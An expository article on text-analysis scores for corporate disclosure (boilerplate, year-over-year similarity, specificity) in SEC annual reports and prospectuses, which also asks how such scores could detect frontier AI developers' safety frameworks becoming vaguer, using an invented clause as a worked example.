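# Text-analysis measures of boilerplate, specificity and stickiness in corporate documents

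## The documents and the properties being measured

Text-analysis measures of corporate disclosure are scores that a computer program calculates from the wording of a company's published documents. Accounting and finance researchers built them to find out how much of a report repeats last year's, how much of its wording other companies share, how many concrete facts it contains and how hard it is to read. Much of the work uses the annual reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A similar question now arises about a far smaller group of texts, the policies in which developers of the most advanced AI systems set out how they will deal with severe risks. Are those policies getting vaguer from one version to the next, and could a score show it?

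### The annual report and its risk section

Most US public companies must file a Form 10-K every year. Its items follow a fixed order, and the SEC's investor guide, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, describes each one. Two items, both mainly prose, matter most here. Item 1A, "Risk Factors", covers the most significant risks to the company or its securities, generally in order of importance. In Item 7, "Management's Discussion and Analysis" (MD&A), managers discuss the year's results, known trends that could affect the company and material changes since the previous period. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the whole report, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements in it. The SEC does not vouch for its accuracy, but SEC staff review filings and send comments to companies whose disclosures look deficient.

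The rules fix the topics but leave most of the wording to the company, which has a legal reason to word the risk section carefully. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a court can dismiss a shareholder lawsuit over a failed forecast if the company had attached "meaningful" cautionary language to it. Companies have put much of that language in the risk section, Item 1A, since the SEC made it mandatory in 2005. Congress's report on the Act warned that boilerplate would not be enough, but it may be enough in practice. According to *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), a working paper on court rulings and SEC comment letters, judges were less likely to find a risk section inadequate when it was long and unspecific, and SEC staff were less likely to query one whose wording resembled that of its industry peers. These are correlations,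 and the finding about judges covers only companies that shareholders had already sued. Companies still have an incentive to write broad warnings, because a narrow warning covers fewer of the things that might go wrong.

The SEC has pushed in the other direction. In August 2020 it revised the rule behind Item 1A because some disclosures had become generic and repetitive, according to Garrett T. Galvin in the National Law Review. The revised text, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company and puts any such risks at the end of the section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". A company whose risk discussion runs past 15 pages must also add a summary of no more than two pages. The first results were poor. An earlier review by the analysts who produced the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate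 Governance's *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (2023) covered 88 companies that filed by early February 2021 and concluded that risk sections were getting longer. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of Regulation S-K, the body of disclosure rules that includes this one, on the ground that companies were burying investors in immaterial information, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Announces Comprehensive Review Of Regulation S-K*.

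### Why researchers turned to computers

Complaints of this kind are old, but for a long time researchers could check them on only a handful of companies. One early study of readability compared 23 bankrupt American firms with 23 solvent ones, and another used nine Australian firms. Far more text became available once the SEC required nearly all companies to file electronically from 1996, and news articles and transcripts of managers' calls with analysts also went online. *Textual Analysis in Accounting and Finance*, a survey of the field by Loughran and McDonald (2016), describes this text as the raw material for the new methods, together with cheap computing power and the techniques that search engines required. Lewis and Young (2018) give the growing amount of prose in company reports as another reason to automate.

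*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) covers 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 firms filed between 1996 and 2013. The reports average about 45,000 words each, or some 3.4 billion words in total. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000 over the period. Firms repeated more of their own earlier text, used more phrasing common to all firms, and referred less often to specific people, places, times and amounts.

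The trend remained after controls for company size, debt, losses, number of business segments and many other factors. To find the source of the growth, Dyer and colleagues used a statistical method that sorts words into topics based on which ones tend to occur together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all the growth in length: fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors. Each became longer when new rules about it took effect. Firms often complied with a new requirement even when it probably mattered less to them, and the text they wrote was especially generic and repetitive. Disclosure requirements can therefore produce the kind of text that regulators criticize.

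### Five properties

Dyer and colleagues scored several attributes because, they wrote, no single one could cover everything a reader of financial statements cares about. Critics of corporate prose distinguish less carefully between properties, and they use "boilerplate" as a general insult. This section gives five properties separate names and illustrates them with invented sentences for an imaginary company in Dayton, Ohio.

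| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Standard wording that many firms share and from which a reader learns little about any one of them | "We face intense competition, which could harm our results." |
| Stickiness | The carrying over of a firm's own wording from one period's document to the next | "We lease our headquarters in Dayton," in the 2023 report and again in the 2024 report |
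| Specificity | The density of concrete, checkable details such as names, amounts, dates and places | "On March 4, 2024 a fire destroyed $12 million of stock at our Dayton warehouse." |
| Vagueness | Wording that leaves an outsider unable to tell whether a statement is true or a commitment was kept | "We will take appropriate steps to protect our stock." |
| Reading difficulty | The effort a reader needs to understand the text | "Indemnification obligations attributable to divested subsidiaries survive notwithstanding contractual termination." |

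The properties often occur together, which is why people confuse them, but any of them can occur without the others. The sentence about the headquarters is both sticky and specific, and repeating it is fine if the company has not moved. "Our fiscal year ends on December 31" is exact, though a great many companies could print it word for word. The promise to take "appropriate steps" is vague but easy to read.

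For commitments, the most important confusion is treating specificity as the opposite of vagueness, because a sentence can be both specific and vague. Suppose the imaginary company writes: "We intend to do more for the Dayton warehouse in 2026." A program that counts details such as places and years would rate this sentence as specific, but at the end of 2026 nobody could tell whether the company had kept its word. Dyer and colleagues use specificity to measure vagueness, as is usual. They report regulators' concern that disclosure had become increasingly vague, and to capture it they count how often a report refers to specific people, places, organizations, times or numbers. This is reasonable for statements about the past, since an auditor can check a date and an amount. Whether a promise can be checked depends more on its verb, the condition that triggers it and who decides whether that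 condition holds.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, a study of more than 15,000 companies outside the United States, define boilerplate as standardized disclosure "so prevalent that it is unlikely to be informative". A program can measure how prevalent a phrase is, but the idea that prevalent phrases are uninformative is an assumption, though a plausible one. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* separates two properties that earlier researchers had both treated as boilerplate, a lack of specific detail and similarity to other firms' text. When the model of court rulings included both, only the lack of detail (along with length) was still associated with the judges' decisions. Similarity to other firms' text was associated with fewer letters from the SEC.

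### Safety frameworks and the example clause

A safety framework is a frontier AI developer's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen firms have published one since, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers to which both belong. Most frameworks set thresholds. The developer describes a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards, or to a pause in deployment or further development, if a model reaches it. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure and values it for its concrete triggers. People outside the company can hold it to such a commitment only if they can tell whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the developer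 then did what it promised. However, the developer writes the text, applies it and can revise it, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already done by the time of the Forum's report. Some of the criteria the Forum quotes also leave a good deal to judgment. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and Amazon's must "appropriately mitigate" it. If every revision left slightly more to the developer's judgment, a framework could keep its headings and length while binding the developer less and less, and a reader who compared the versions by eye might not notice.

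A text in which the loosening is known beforehand makes it easier to compare the measures on equal terms. The following invented clause imitates the if-then form of real frameworks.

> Version 1: "If a model meets the biological-weapons threshold, we will pause its deployment until two outside laboratories confirm that the safeguards work. We will publish their findings within 30 days."

> Version 2: "If a model may approach the biological-weapons threshold, we will consider pausing its deployment until we judge that appropriate safeguards work. We may publish relevant findings."

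Four things are gone from Version 2:

- A firm trigger. "Meets" has become "may approach", and no test result settles whether a model may be approaching something.
- A firm action. "Will pause" has become "will consider pausing", and "will publish" has become "may publish". A developer could hold one meeting, decide against a pause and have complied in full.
- Outside confirmation. The two laboratories have disappeared, and the developer now judges its own safeguards.
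- A deadline. The 30 days have no successor.

Version 2 does apply earlier, because "approach" covers more cases than "meets", but it only imposes a duty to consider. Version 1 also has gaps. It doesn't specify who picks the laboratories or what it means for safeguards to "work", and it relies on another passage to define the threshold. But it is much easier to catch a developer breaking Version 1.

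### Turning words into scores

The simplest way to turn such a text into data is to count its words. Version 1 has 29, if "biological-weapons" counts as one, and Version 2 has 26. From Version 1 to Version 2, "will" drops from two occurrences to one, "may" rises from none to two, and "laboratories" drops from one to none, while "model", "threshold", "deployment" and "safeguards" occur once in each. A table of these counts, with a row for each word and a column for each document, is called a term-document matrix, and many published scores can be calculated from this matrix alone. Researchers call the approach a "bag of words" because it ignores word order.

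Word order hardly matters for some purposes, but it can matter a great deal for commitments. "The laboratory will not release the model until the board agrees" and "The board will not release the model until the laboratory agrees" contain exactly the same words but give the veto to different people. Counting n-grams, or sequences of *n* consecutive words, can detect this difference, while counting single words cannot. A sentence of *m* words contains *m* − 3 sequences of four words, called tetragrams, so each of these 11-word sentences has eight. The first sentence begins with the tetragrams "the laboratory will not" and "laboratory will not release". The two sentences share four of their eight tetragrams. Longer sequences are also better evidence of copying, since two writers are unlikely to use the same long phrase by chance. However, comparing n-grams shows only that the wording differs,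 not which arrangement is safer.

Reliability is one of two tests a score needs to pass before it deserves much trust. A score is reliable if measuring the same text again, with the same rater or another, gives the same result. With human raters this means agreement. When Dyer and colleagues sorted their 150 topics into 13 broader categories, two people sorted them independently and agreed in most cases, and a member of the team decided the rest. To check the topics themselves, they gave research assistants six words, five of which the program had put in one topic, and asked them to pick the word that didn't belong. The more often the assistants and the program agreed, the more sense the topics made to a human reader.

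A counting program returns the same number each time it runs on the same file, but two programs may disagree because each needs a rule for what counts as text. Loughran and McDonald give the example of a 2004 filing by Potomac Electric Power that put the formatting code for tables around every ordinary paragraph. A program that strips out tables first, as many do, would delete the prose. Such oddities are more common in some years and among firms of some sizes, so they do not average out in a large sample and can be mistaken for a trend.

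Construct validity is whether a score measures the property it is named after. It is harder to achieve than reliability, and a perfectly reliable score can lack it. Loughran and McDonald point out that a program that counts "may" as a sign of uncertainty and ignores capital letters will show a false seasonal pattern in corporate uncertainty, because it also counts the month. A list of positive words that includes "best" inflates the positive score of the retailer Best Buy. The Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling needed to read a text from sentence length and the share of long words, gives the same result when the words within each sentence are shuffled into gibberish.

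Researchers usually defend a score's validity by showing that it correlates with something it should be related to. Lang and Stice-Lawrence, who call their own constructs inherently imprecise, tested theirs this way and found that companies with less boilerplate tended to have shares that were easier to trade, more analysts following them and more institutional investors. This support is useful but indirect, because a complicated business may produce both difficult text and wary investors without one causing the other.

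The example clause allows a cruder, more direct check. Version 2 was written to be vaguer than Version 1, so a valid measure of vagueness should rank it higher, and for the right reason. Counting the word "may" ranks the two correctly, but it would also score the sentence "We may not deploy the model until two outside laboratories confirm that the safeguards work" as vaguer, even though "may" there is part of a flat prohibition.

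## Year-over-year similarity as a measure of stickiness

Comparing a document with the previous year's version does not require a list of words chosen in advance, as counting words such as "may" does. A program measures how much wording the two texts share, and a high score means that the firm carried over most of what it had already written. Researchers have to make several choices in setting up the comparison, and each affects the score.

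### From two documents to one number

The program first has to find the right part of the filing. Some studies compare whole 10-Ks and others single items, as *Utilizing Pre-trained and Large Language Models for 10-K Items Segmentation* (2025) notes. To isolate an item, a program usually searches for its heading and the next one. *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals* (2026), a study of 261 firms, treats the text between the headings of Item 7 and Item 7A as the MD&A. This is difficult because companies format headings differently and the same headings also appear in the table of contents. The average MD&A in that study was about 6,800 characters, or roughly 1,100 words. That is very short for a section of a report that typically runs to tens of thousands of words, so the program may have captured only part of the section in many filings.

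Next the program builds a term-document matrix. The two versions of the example clause use 33 different words between them, so each version becomes a column of 33 counts. Such a column is a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / ( √Σ xᵢ² × √Σ yᵢ² )

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the counts of word *i* in the two texts. The score is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions, even if one is twice as long.

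In Version 1, "the", "we" and "will" occur twice and 23 other words occur once, so the squared counts add up to 3 × 4 + 23 = 35. In Version 2, "we" occurs three times, "may" twice and 21 other words once, so the squared counts add up to 9 + 4 + 21 = 34. The versions share 16 words. Multiplying each shared word's count in Version 1 by its count in Version 2 gives 6 for "we", 2 each for "the" and "will", and 1 for each of the other 13, which add up to 23. The cosine similarity is therefore 23 / √(35 × 34), or about 0.67.

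Most researchers preprocess the text before counting words. Stemming reduces words to a common root, so that "pause" and "pausing" count as the same word. Many programs also delete stop words, very common words such as "the" and "that", which are assumed to carry no information. Stop-word lists often include "will", and some include "may". Deleting these words is a bad idea when the text is made of promises, because they distinguish duties from options.

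A gentler way to play down common words is to weight each count by the word's rarity. The usual formula is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency":

weight = count × log(N / n)

N is the number of documents in the collection and n the number that contain the word. A word found in every document gets a weight of log 1, which is zero. The idea goes back to Spärck Jones (1972), *A Statistical Interpretation of Term Specificity and Its Application in Retrieval*, which dealt with searching document collections. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *US Filings No News Is Good News* uses it to compare filings section by section. The weighting depends on having a large collection. If the collection consisted only of the two versions of the example clause, every word they share would get a weight of zero, and the cosine would drop from 0.67 to 0. Many programs smooth the formula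 to avoid exact zeros, but the weights still depend on which other documents are in the collection. This matters little with tens of thousands of annual reports but could matter a lot with a dozen safety frameworks.

### Jaccard similarity and edit distance

Jaccard similarity ignores how often a word occurs and asks only whether it occurs. If A and B are the sets of different words in the two texts,

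J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of words in both texts divided by the number in either. For the example clause this is 16/33, or about 0.48.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It can work on letters, but for documents words make more sense. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first *i* words of one text and the first *j* words of the other. Then d(i, 0) = i, d(0, j) = j, and

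d(i, j) = min { d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if word *i* of one text and word *j* of the other are the same, and 1 if they differ. The three options correspond to deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. Fourteen edits turn Version 1 into Version 2. Dividing by the length of the longer version, 29 words, and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity of 0.52. Unlike the cosine of single-word counts and the Jaccard score, edit distance depends on word order.

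| Calculation | Similarity of Versions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Cosine, raw word counts | 0.67 |
| Cosine, after stemming | 0.70 |
| Cosine, without 11 common words, among them "will" and "may" | 0.53 |
| Cosine, counting five-word sequences | 0.05 |
| Jaccard | 0.48 |
| Edit distance, as a share of the longer version | 0.52 |

The two versions have only one five-word sequence in common, "the biological-weapons threshold, we will", which explains the very low score in that row. *Testing and Validating the Cosine Similarity Measure for Textual Analysis in Accounting* nonetheless concludes that counting five-word sequences is reliable and valid, and a workable alternative to the usual method of counting single words. A two-sentence clause is an extreme case, since a few edits break nearly every sequence in it. But the scores in the table vary so much that a single score can be called high or low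 only by comparison with scores the same program produced for comparable documents.

### Change without direction

Cosine similarity, Jaccard similarity and edit distance don't depend on which version came first, so they give a tightening and the reverse loosening the same score. If the developer had published Version 2 first and then tightened it into Version 1, the cosine would still be 0.67, because xᵢyᵢ equals yᵢxᵢ. The Jaccard score would still be 16/33, because the shared words and the combined vocabulary would be the same. The edit distance would still be 14, with insertions and deletions swapped.

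The size of the score is not a good guide to how much a commitment has changed, either. Take Version 1 and replace only the first "will" with "may", so that the developer "may pause" deployment. The duty to pause has gone, and the cosine is 0.97. Now take this rewording of Version 1, which keeps every part of the commitment:

> "Once a system reaches the biological-weapons threshold, we will suspend its release until two independent labs verify that the protections function. We will make their results public within 30 days."

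The faithful rewording has a cosine similarity of 0.65 and a Jaccard score of 0.36 with Version 1. By both measures it is a bigger change than Version 2, which dropped the outside laboratories and the deadline.

Real filings mix the two kinds of change. Nguyen and Shim (2026), of the asset manager Research Affiliates, compare Citigroup's successive 10-Ks in *Reading Between the Lines*. The bank's Jaccard score fell from 0.72 for its 2006 report to 0.50 for its 2007 report, which it filed in February 2008 as the subprime crisis deepened. The scores of four other large American banks rose slightly that year. The measure therefore singled out the bank that soon needed three government rescues. In the 2007 report, Citigroup added a section on its exposure to real estate and expanded its discussion of subprime holdings, but it also folded several detailed business lines, such as U.S. credit cards,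 into broader segments. An investor would learn more from some of these changes than from others, but the score does not separate them.

### Document length

Similarity also rises with the length of the documents, even when nobody copies anything. Imagine two writers who each draw *n* words at random from the same pool of English. Let S be the chance that two words drawn from the pool are the same, which is roughly 0.01. The expected top of the cosine fraction is n²S, and the expected sum of squares for each text is n²S + n(1 − S). The cosine is therefore approximately

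S / ( S + (1 − S)/n )

For two texts whose words are drawn at random from the same distribution, the expected cosine similarity is 0.50 at 100 words, 0.91 at 1,000 words and 0.99 at 10,000 words. Chance strongly affects which words appear in a short text, but as texts get longer, common words such as "the" and "of" settle into the same proportions for every writer, and the word-count vectors point in almost the same direction. Real writers do not draw words at random, and weighting words by rarity weakens the effect, but long texts still tend to look more alike than short ones. Spärck Jones noticed a related problem in libraries, where a document is more likely to match any given search the more terms an indexer attaches to it.

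Jaccard scores have a different problem with length, in that new words lower the score even when the old text is unchanged. If a company keeps all of last year's section and adds a part that raises the number of distinct words from 2,000 to 3,000, the score drops to 0.67.

A researcher can correct for length by using the whole sample to estimate the normal score for a document of a given length, then keeping only each document's difference from that score. The correction matters most when studying trends. Annual reports grew longer for years, so uncorrected cosine similarity would have made them look increasingly sticky even if firms had revised them as diligently as before.

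### Brown and Tucker's test

Brown and Tucker (2011) introduced the cosine measure to accounting research in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*. For the years 1997 to 2006, they scored how much each firm's MD&A differed from the previous year's and adjusted the scores for length. They started from an SEC complaint that these sections told investors too little.

Text can stay unchanged for an innocent reason, as with the repeated sentence about the Dayton headquarters. A company with nothing new to report would get the same score as one that copied last year's text because nobody bothered to update it. Comparing two texts cannot separate these cases, because the texts don't show why the wording stayed the same.

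Brown and Tucker therefore also measured how much the firm's economic situation had changed. The MD&A rule requires managers to discuss "significant economic changes" that materially affected results, as quoted in FindLaw's *MD&A in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, so there is reason to expect the text to change when the firm's situation does. An MD&A that stays the same is potentially uninformative after such a change, but is no cause for suspicion after a quiet year.

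They found that firms with larger economic changes revised the section more. Managers revised it more after changes in liquidity and capital resources than after changes in operations. The link between economic changes and revisions is the best evidence that the score captures something real, because it should not exist if managers rolled the text forward regardless of events or rewrote it only for style. But the link is an average across many firms, so it doesn't identify which firms neglected their updates.

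Brown and Tucker found that share prices moved more around the filing of a 10-K when the firm had changed its MD&A more, but the measured change was unrelated to analysts' revisions of their earnings forecasts. They infer that investors use the MD&A and analysts don't. However, a big event at a company can cause both a heavy rewrite and a large price move, which may explain part of the price result.

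Over the period, revision scores declined even as the sections got longer, and the price response to revision weakened. Brown and Tucker take this as a sign that the MD&A was becoming less useful. The decline in revision fits the later finding by Dyer and colleagues that annual reports grew stickier up to 2013. The weaker price response is more disputable evidence, because Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) argue in *Lazy Prices* that investors overlook changes to filings at first and that prices catch up only later. If so, a muted reaction on the day may reflect investors' inattention more than a lack of useful information in the text.

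The comparison with economic change also has weaknesses. Firms sometimes revise their disclosures for reasons unrelated to their business. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies that had received no SEC comment letter changed their risk sections after the SEC sent one to an industry leader or peer. Firms can also hide economic changes. Nguyen and Shim report that similarity scores gave little warning about Enron and WorldCom, which committed fraud, or about Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed too quickly for its filings to reflect it. For a safety framework, the counterpart of economic change would be what the developer has learned about its models since the last version. That is much harder to quantify than a fall in earnings, and outsiders know only part of it.

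### Comparing meanings instead of words

Word counts don't account for synonyms. The cosine formula treats "laboratories" and "labs" as no more related than "laboratories" and "threshold", which is why the faithful rewording of Version 1 scored so low. Embeddings are meant to fix this. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network assigns to a word or a whole document so that words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings. The researcher applies the same cosine formula to the embeddings instead of the counts.

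*Textual Changes in 10-Ks and Stock Price Crash Risk* (2023) does this with Doc2Vec. It trains the network on 249,470 annual reports, then represents each report by 300 numbers. Across 31,195 pairs of successive reports between 1994 and 2018, the average similarity was 0.67. The example clause happens to have the same score on raw counts, which shows that equal scores can describe very different changes, since the average reflects a routine annual update while the edit to the clause removed the substance of a commitment. The Doc2Vec scores predicted later crashes in a firm's share price better than word counts did.

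The paper abandons word counts because they ignore both word order and relations of meaning. Its own method mostly addresses the second problem. To save computing time, it uses a variant of Doc2Vec called "distributed bag of words", which trains the vector for each document to predict which words occur in it, with little regard to their order. It also deletes stop words beforehand. Newer models take the surrounding sentence into account. *Contextualizing Tax Outcomes*, an accounting paper, uses one of these, SBERT, which was designed for comparing sentences, to turn each firm's MD&A into a single embedding.

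Embedding scores are harder to check than raw-count scores. In the raw-count calculation, anyone can see that "we" supplied 6 of the 23 points of overlap and judge whether that makes sense. *A Training-Free, Alignment-Free Approach to Corporate Intelligence* (2026) objects that there is no practical way to trace an embedding score back to the sentences that produced it. It also points out that adding new documents means retraining the network, and that scores from separately trained networks are not comparable without a further step, which introduces its own errors. A researcher who follows one document over several years should therefore score every version with the same network.

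Embeddings may also miss changes in commitments, because "we will pause" and "we will consider pausing" appear in similar passages, next to much the same words. An embedding would probably rate the faithful rewording as very close to Version 1, which is right, but it would probably rate Version 2 as very close too.

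## Shared phrases across firms as a measure of boilerplate

Comparing a firm's risk section with last year's version does not reveal whether the firm copied new text from competitors. Detecting that requires a collection of other firms' documents and a rule for how common a phrase must be before it counts as standard wording. Lang and Stice-Lawrence developed such a rule for annual reports.

### From common phrases to a score

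The method works with tetragrams and has five steps:

1. List every tetragram in every report, without letting any of them run across the end of a sentence.
2. Within each country, keep the tetragrams that occur in at least 30% of the reports or, on average, at least five times per report.
3. Flag those that occur in at least 60% of the country's reports.
4. Discard the ones that are too common, meaning those in more than 80% of the country's reports or in at least 75% of the reports from all countries together.
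5. Mark every sentence that contains a remaining flagged tetragram. The score is the number of words in marked sentences as a percentage of all words in the report.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence added the fourth step, a ceiling on how common a phrase can be, because the third step had also caught grammatical phrases, such as "as a result of", and wording from regulations or the auditor's letter. They guessed that the most widespread phrases would be of these kinds and checked this on American reports, where the ceiling did remove grammatical phrases and the required wording on internal controls. A phrase therefore counts as boilerplate only if it is common but falls below the ceiling.

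In some places Lang and Stice-Lawrence describe excluding overly common phrases, but in another they describe excluding the sentences that contain them, so anyone reproducing their score has to choose one method. Under the second method, "As a result of intense competition, our margins may suffer" would not be counted however many firms used it, because it opens with an excluded phrase.

### What moves when the cut-offs move

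The 30% cut-off mainly saves computing time, since any phrase that meets the 60% cut-off also meets the 30% one. Lowering the 60% minimum or raising the upper limits adds phrases and raises every score. Shorter phrases would also raise scores, because documents are more likely to share three-word phrases than four-word ones. Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that three-word phrases worked less well in their early tests.

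Marking whole sentences magnifies the effect of each of these choices. One four-word match makes all 40 words of a sentence count as boilerplate, even if the other 36 report a loss at a particular factory. Lang and Stice-Lawrence therefore tried two stricter versions, one that left sentences with informative numbers unmarked and one that marked a sentence only if common phrases and stop words made up at least 60% of it. Both correlated with the main score and left the conclusions unchanged, which suggests that the method ranks reports fairly consistently.

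Lang and Stice-Lawrence put the median report at 7% boilerplate, while Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence put the median American 10-K at 29%. The second definition counts a tetragram as boilerplate if at least 75% of firms use it in a given fiscal year, and it mentions no upper limit. American reports may well contain more boilerplate, but the two definitions also pick out largely different phrases. Within a single country, they overlap only on phrases that 75% to 80% of reports contain.

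### The switch to international accounting standards

The main test of the score covers 87,608 English-language annual reports from 1998 to 2011 by more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States. The median score rose from 5.9% in 1998 to 7.9% in 2004, then fell to 5.4% by 2011. The 2004 peak came just before many countries made International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules, mandatory in 2005.

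Lang and Stice-Lawrence compared companies that had to adopt the standards that year with companies that never adopted them. This difference-in-differences design subtracts the second group's change from the first's to remove worldwide trends. Adoption lowered the boilerplate score by 0.58 percentage points overall and by 1.57 points in English-speaking countries. The typical score is about 7%, so the overall effect is modest and the effect in English-speaking countries is substantial. The rest of the text grew by about a fifth. They conclude that the standards improved disclosure.

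Part of the drop may come from how the method builds its list of phrases. Lang and Stice-Lawrence describe counting phrases by country and don't mention separating them by year. If they pooled the years, a stock phrase introduced with the new standards would have been unlikely to qualify, because the older reports could not contain it. Of the 14,046 British reports in the sample, 8,513 (60.6%) date from 2005 onward, so a new phrase would have had to appear in 99% of those to reach the 60% floor. Old national boilerplate would then have disappeared from the score as firms dropped it, while the new international boilerplate went uncounted. Counting phrases separately for each year, as Dyer and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

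Other evidence suggests that the score still reflected something investors care about. Adopters in general gained analysts after the switch, but those with the largest increases in a combined measure of boilerplate and reading difficulty gained none, and mutual funds' holdings in them fell.

### American annual reports from 1996 to 2013

Dyer and colleagues used phrase-matching to measure boilerplate in 10-Ks and found that it roughly tripled while the reports doubled in length. Redundancy, which they define as sentences that appear word for word elsewhere in the same report, rose from 800 words to almost 3,300 in the median filing. Specificity declined. Software that recognizes names, amounts and dates found about 52 such items per 1,000 words on average, and the number fell by about 0.7 a year after controls for company characteristics, or some 12 items over the period.

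They measured stickiness with the same kind of matching, but counted a sentence as sticky if it contained an eight-word phrase from the firm's own report of the previous year. By this definition, 67% of the median report is sticky. The number of sticky words also tripled.

Unlike the cosine similarity of two versions, this score is a share of the new text only, so deletions don't affect it. A firm that cut one commitment and kept everything else word for word would score 100%. Small edits can also leave the score unchanged. If Version 1 of the example clause changes only from "will pause" to "may pause", the rest of that sentence still contains eight-word phrases from the original, so the clause scores 100% even though the duty to pause has gone. Version 2 scores zero because it shares no run of more than five words with Version 1.

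To explain the trends, Dyer and colleagues assigned each paragraph to the topic that dominated it, using the statistical model that had sorted the words into 150 topics. They could then score the text on each topic separately. The three topics that had grown most were unlike the rest of the report:

| Topic | Boilerplate | Sticky text | Specific items per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 26 |
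| Fair value and impairment | 36% | 84% | 19 |
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 14 |
| Text not written to comply with a particular disclosure rule | 23% | 65% | 54 |

The timing links these topics to regulation. Fair-value text was almost absent before 2007 and rose sharply in 2007 and 2008, as a new accounting standard took effect. Text on internal controls rose sharply when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's certification rules came in during 2004 and 2005, peaked at 3,900 words in 2006, and fell to about 2,100 after auditors were allowed to merge two reports into one. In 16,038 annual reports from outside the United States, Dyer and colleagues found almost no American-style text on internal controls or risk factors, and no increase in it. This makes it unlikely that firms everywhere were just becoming wordier on these subjects.

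Their conclusion that the three topics account for virtually all of the growth in length needs a qualification. At the median, the three topics added about 8,600 words and the next topic fewer than 600, but the median report grew by about 27,000. The topic medians need not sum to the median for the whole report, because a topic that fills many pages in one industry and is absent from the others has a median near zero. Growth in such topics would hardly show in the medians.

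The 87% for internal controls also needs careful reading, because the rules prescribe much of what firms and auditors write on the subject. Lang and Stice-Lawrence designed their ceiling to remove this kind of wording, so some of the increase in boilerplate that Dyer and colleagues measured is text that the earlier method would have classed as harmless.

The results for risk factors are more troubling because firms have more freedom there. Companies with volatile share prices had often described their risks voluntarily before the SEC required it in 2005, and they added relatively little afterward. Companies with stable share prices added a lot, and their text contained more boilerplate and fewer specifics. After the fair-value standard, by contrast, firms with many intangible assets, for which it mattered most, added more than twice as much text as firms with few.

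### Copied wording in share offerings

Investors already know the companies that publish annual reports, but a prospectus for an initial public offering is often their main source of information about the company. The harm from generic wording should therefore be easier to see in a prospectus. McClane (2019), in *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking*, studied 2,751 initial public offerings between 1996 and 2015 and measured how much of each prospectus repeated language from other companies' deals.

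Each additional 10% of boilerplate was associated with about $65,000 less in legal fees, but also with as much as $6 million in lost proceeds, because the company sold its shares further below the price the market would have paid. Companies with more boilerplate were also more likely to be sued, analysts disagreed more in their recommendations, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider on the first day of trading. All three are signs that investors had too little information.

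McClane uses the online furniture retailer Wayfair as an example. Its prospectus warned of competition from furniture stores, department stores and online marketplaces but did not name Overstock.com, a close rival with a similar business model. Half of Wayfair's risk factors contained wording copied from other companies' recent deals, compared with an average of 32%. When analysts pointed out the omission some months later, the shares fell more than 11% in a day. Investors sued, but a judge dismissed the case.

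The figures are associations, and some of the $6 million probably has other causes. A young company with an unproven product has few specifics to disclose, and investors would demand a discount on its shares however well its lawyers wrote. McClane controlled for other relevant factors, but it is hard to control for how much a company could have disclosed. He attributes the association to companies using boilerplate in place of producing information, either to obscure sensitive facts or to cut short their investigation of the business. He found no link between boilerplate and the SEC's scrutiny of a prospectus, whereas the working paper on comment letters about annual reports did find a link.

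### The case for shared wording

Legal scholars whose work McClane reviews hold that standard terms can inform readers efficiently, because people in a market learn what the terms mean. Anne Tucker, Susan Navarro Smelcer and Yusen Xia extend this argument to investment funds in *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate*, a 2026 CLS Blue Sky Blog post that summarizes a longer article. They examined 23,828 fund prospectuses from 2011 to 2022 and found that about 80% of the wording on strategy and risk carried over from one year to the next. They consider this sensible because lawyers, compliance staff, outside counsel and independent directors all have to agree to a change, and regulators can approve familiar wording faster.

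If changing the text is expensive, a change should be informative. The 5% of funds that revised their strategy descriptions most in a given year also made the largest and most variable shifts in their holdings, while funds with stable text kept stable portfolios. The paper advises brokers and pension administrators to concentrate on what has changed instead of rereading every prospectus in full. It also finds that funds under one manager share much more language with each other than with similar funds under other managers, and calls this shared text "house language".

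The evidence about holdings is good, and it agrees with Brown and Tucker's finding that a firm's MD&A changes more when its circumstances do. But that evidence concerns stickiness, the reuse of a document's wording from year to year. House language is shared across funds, but only among those with the same lawyers. Neither result shows that investors learn anything about a particular firm from a phrase that its competitors also use.

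Lang and Stice-Lawrence found better support for shared wording with a different score, which measures how closely each report's vocabulary matches that of companies of similar size in the same industry. They considered a close match desirable because it lets investors compare firms. Companies whose vocabulary resembled that of American peers had more analysts and institutional investors, while companies with more boilerplate had fewer of both. Readers seem to benefit when companies use the same terms, but not when they use the same sentences.

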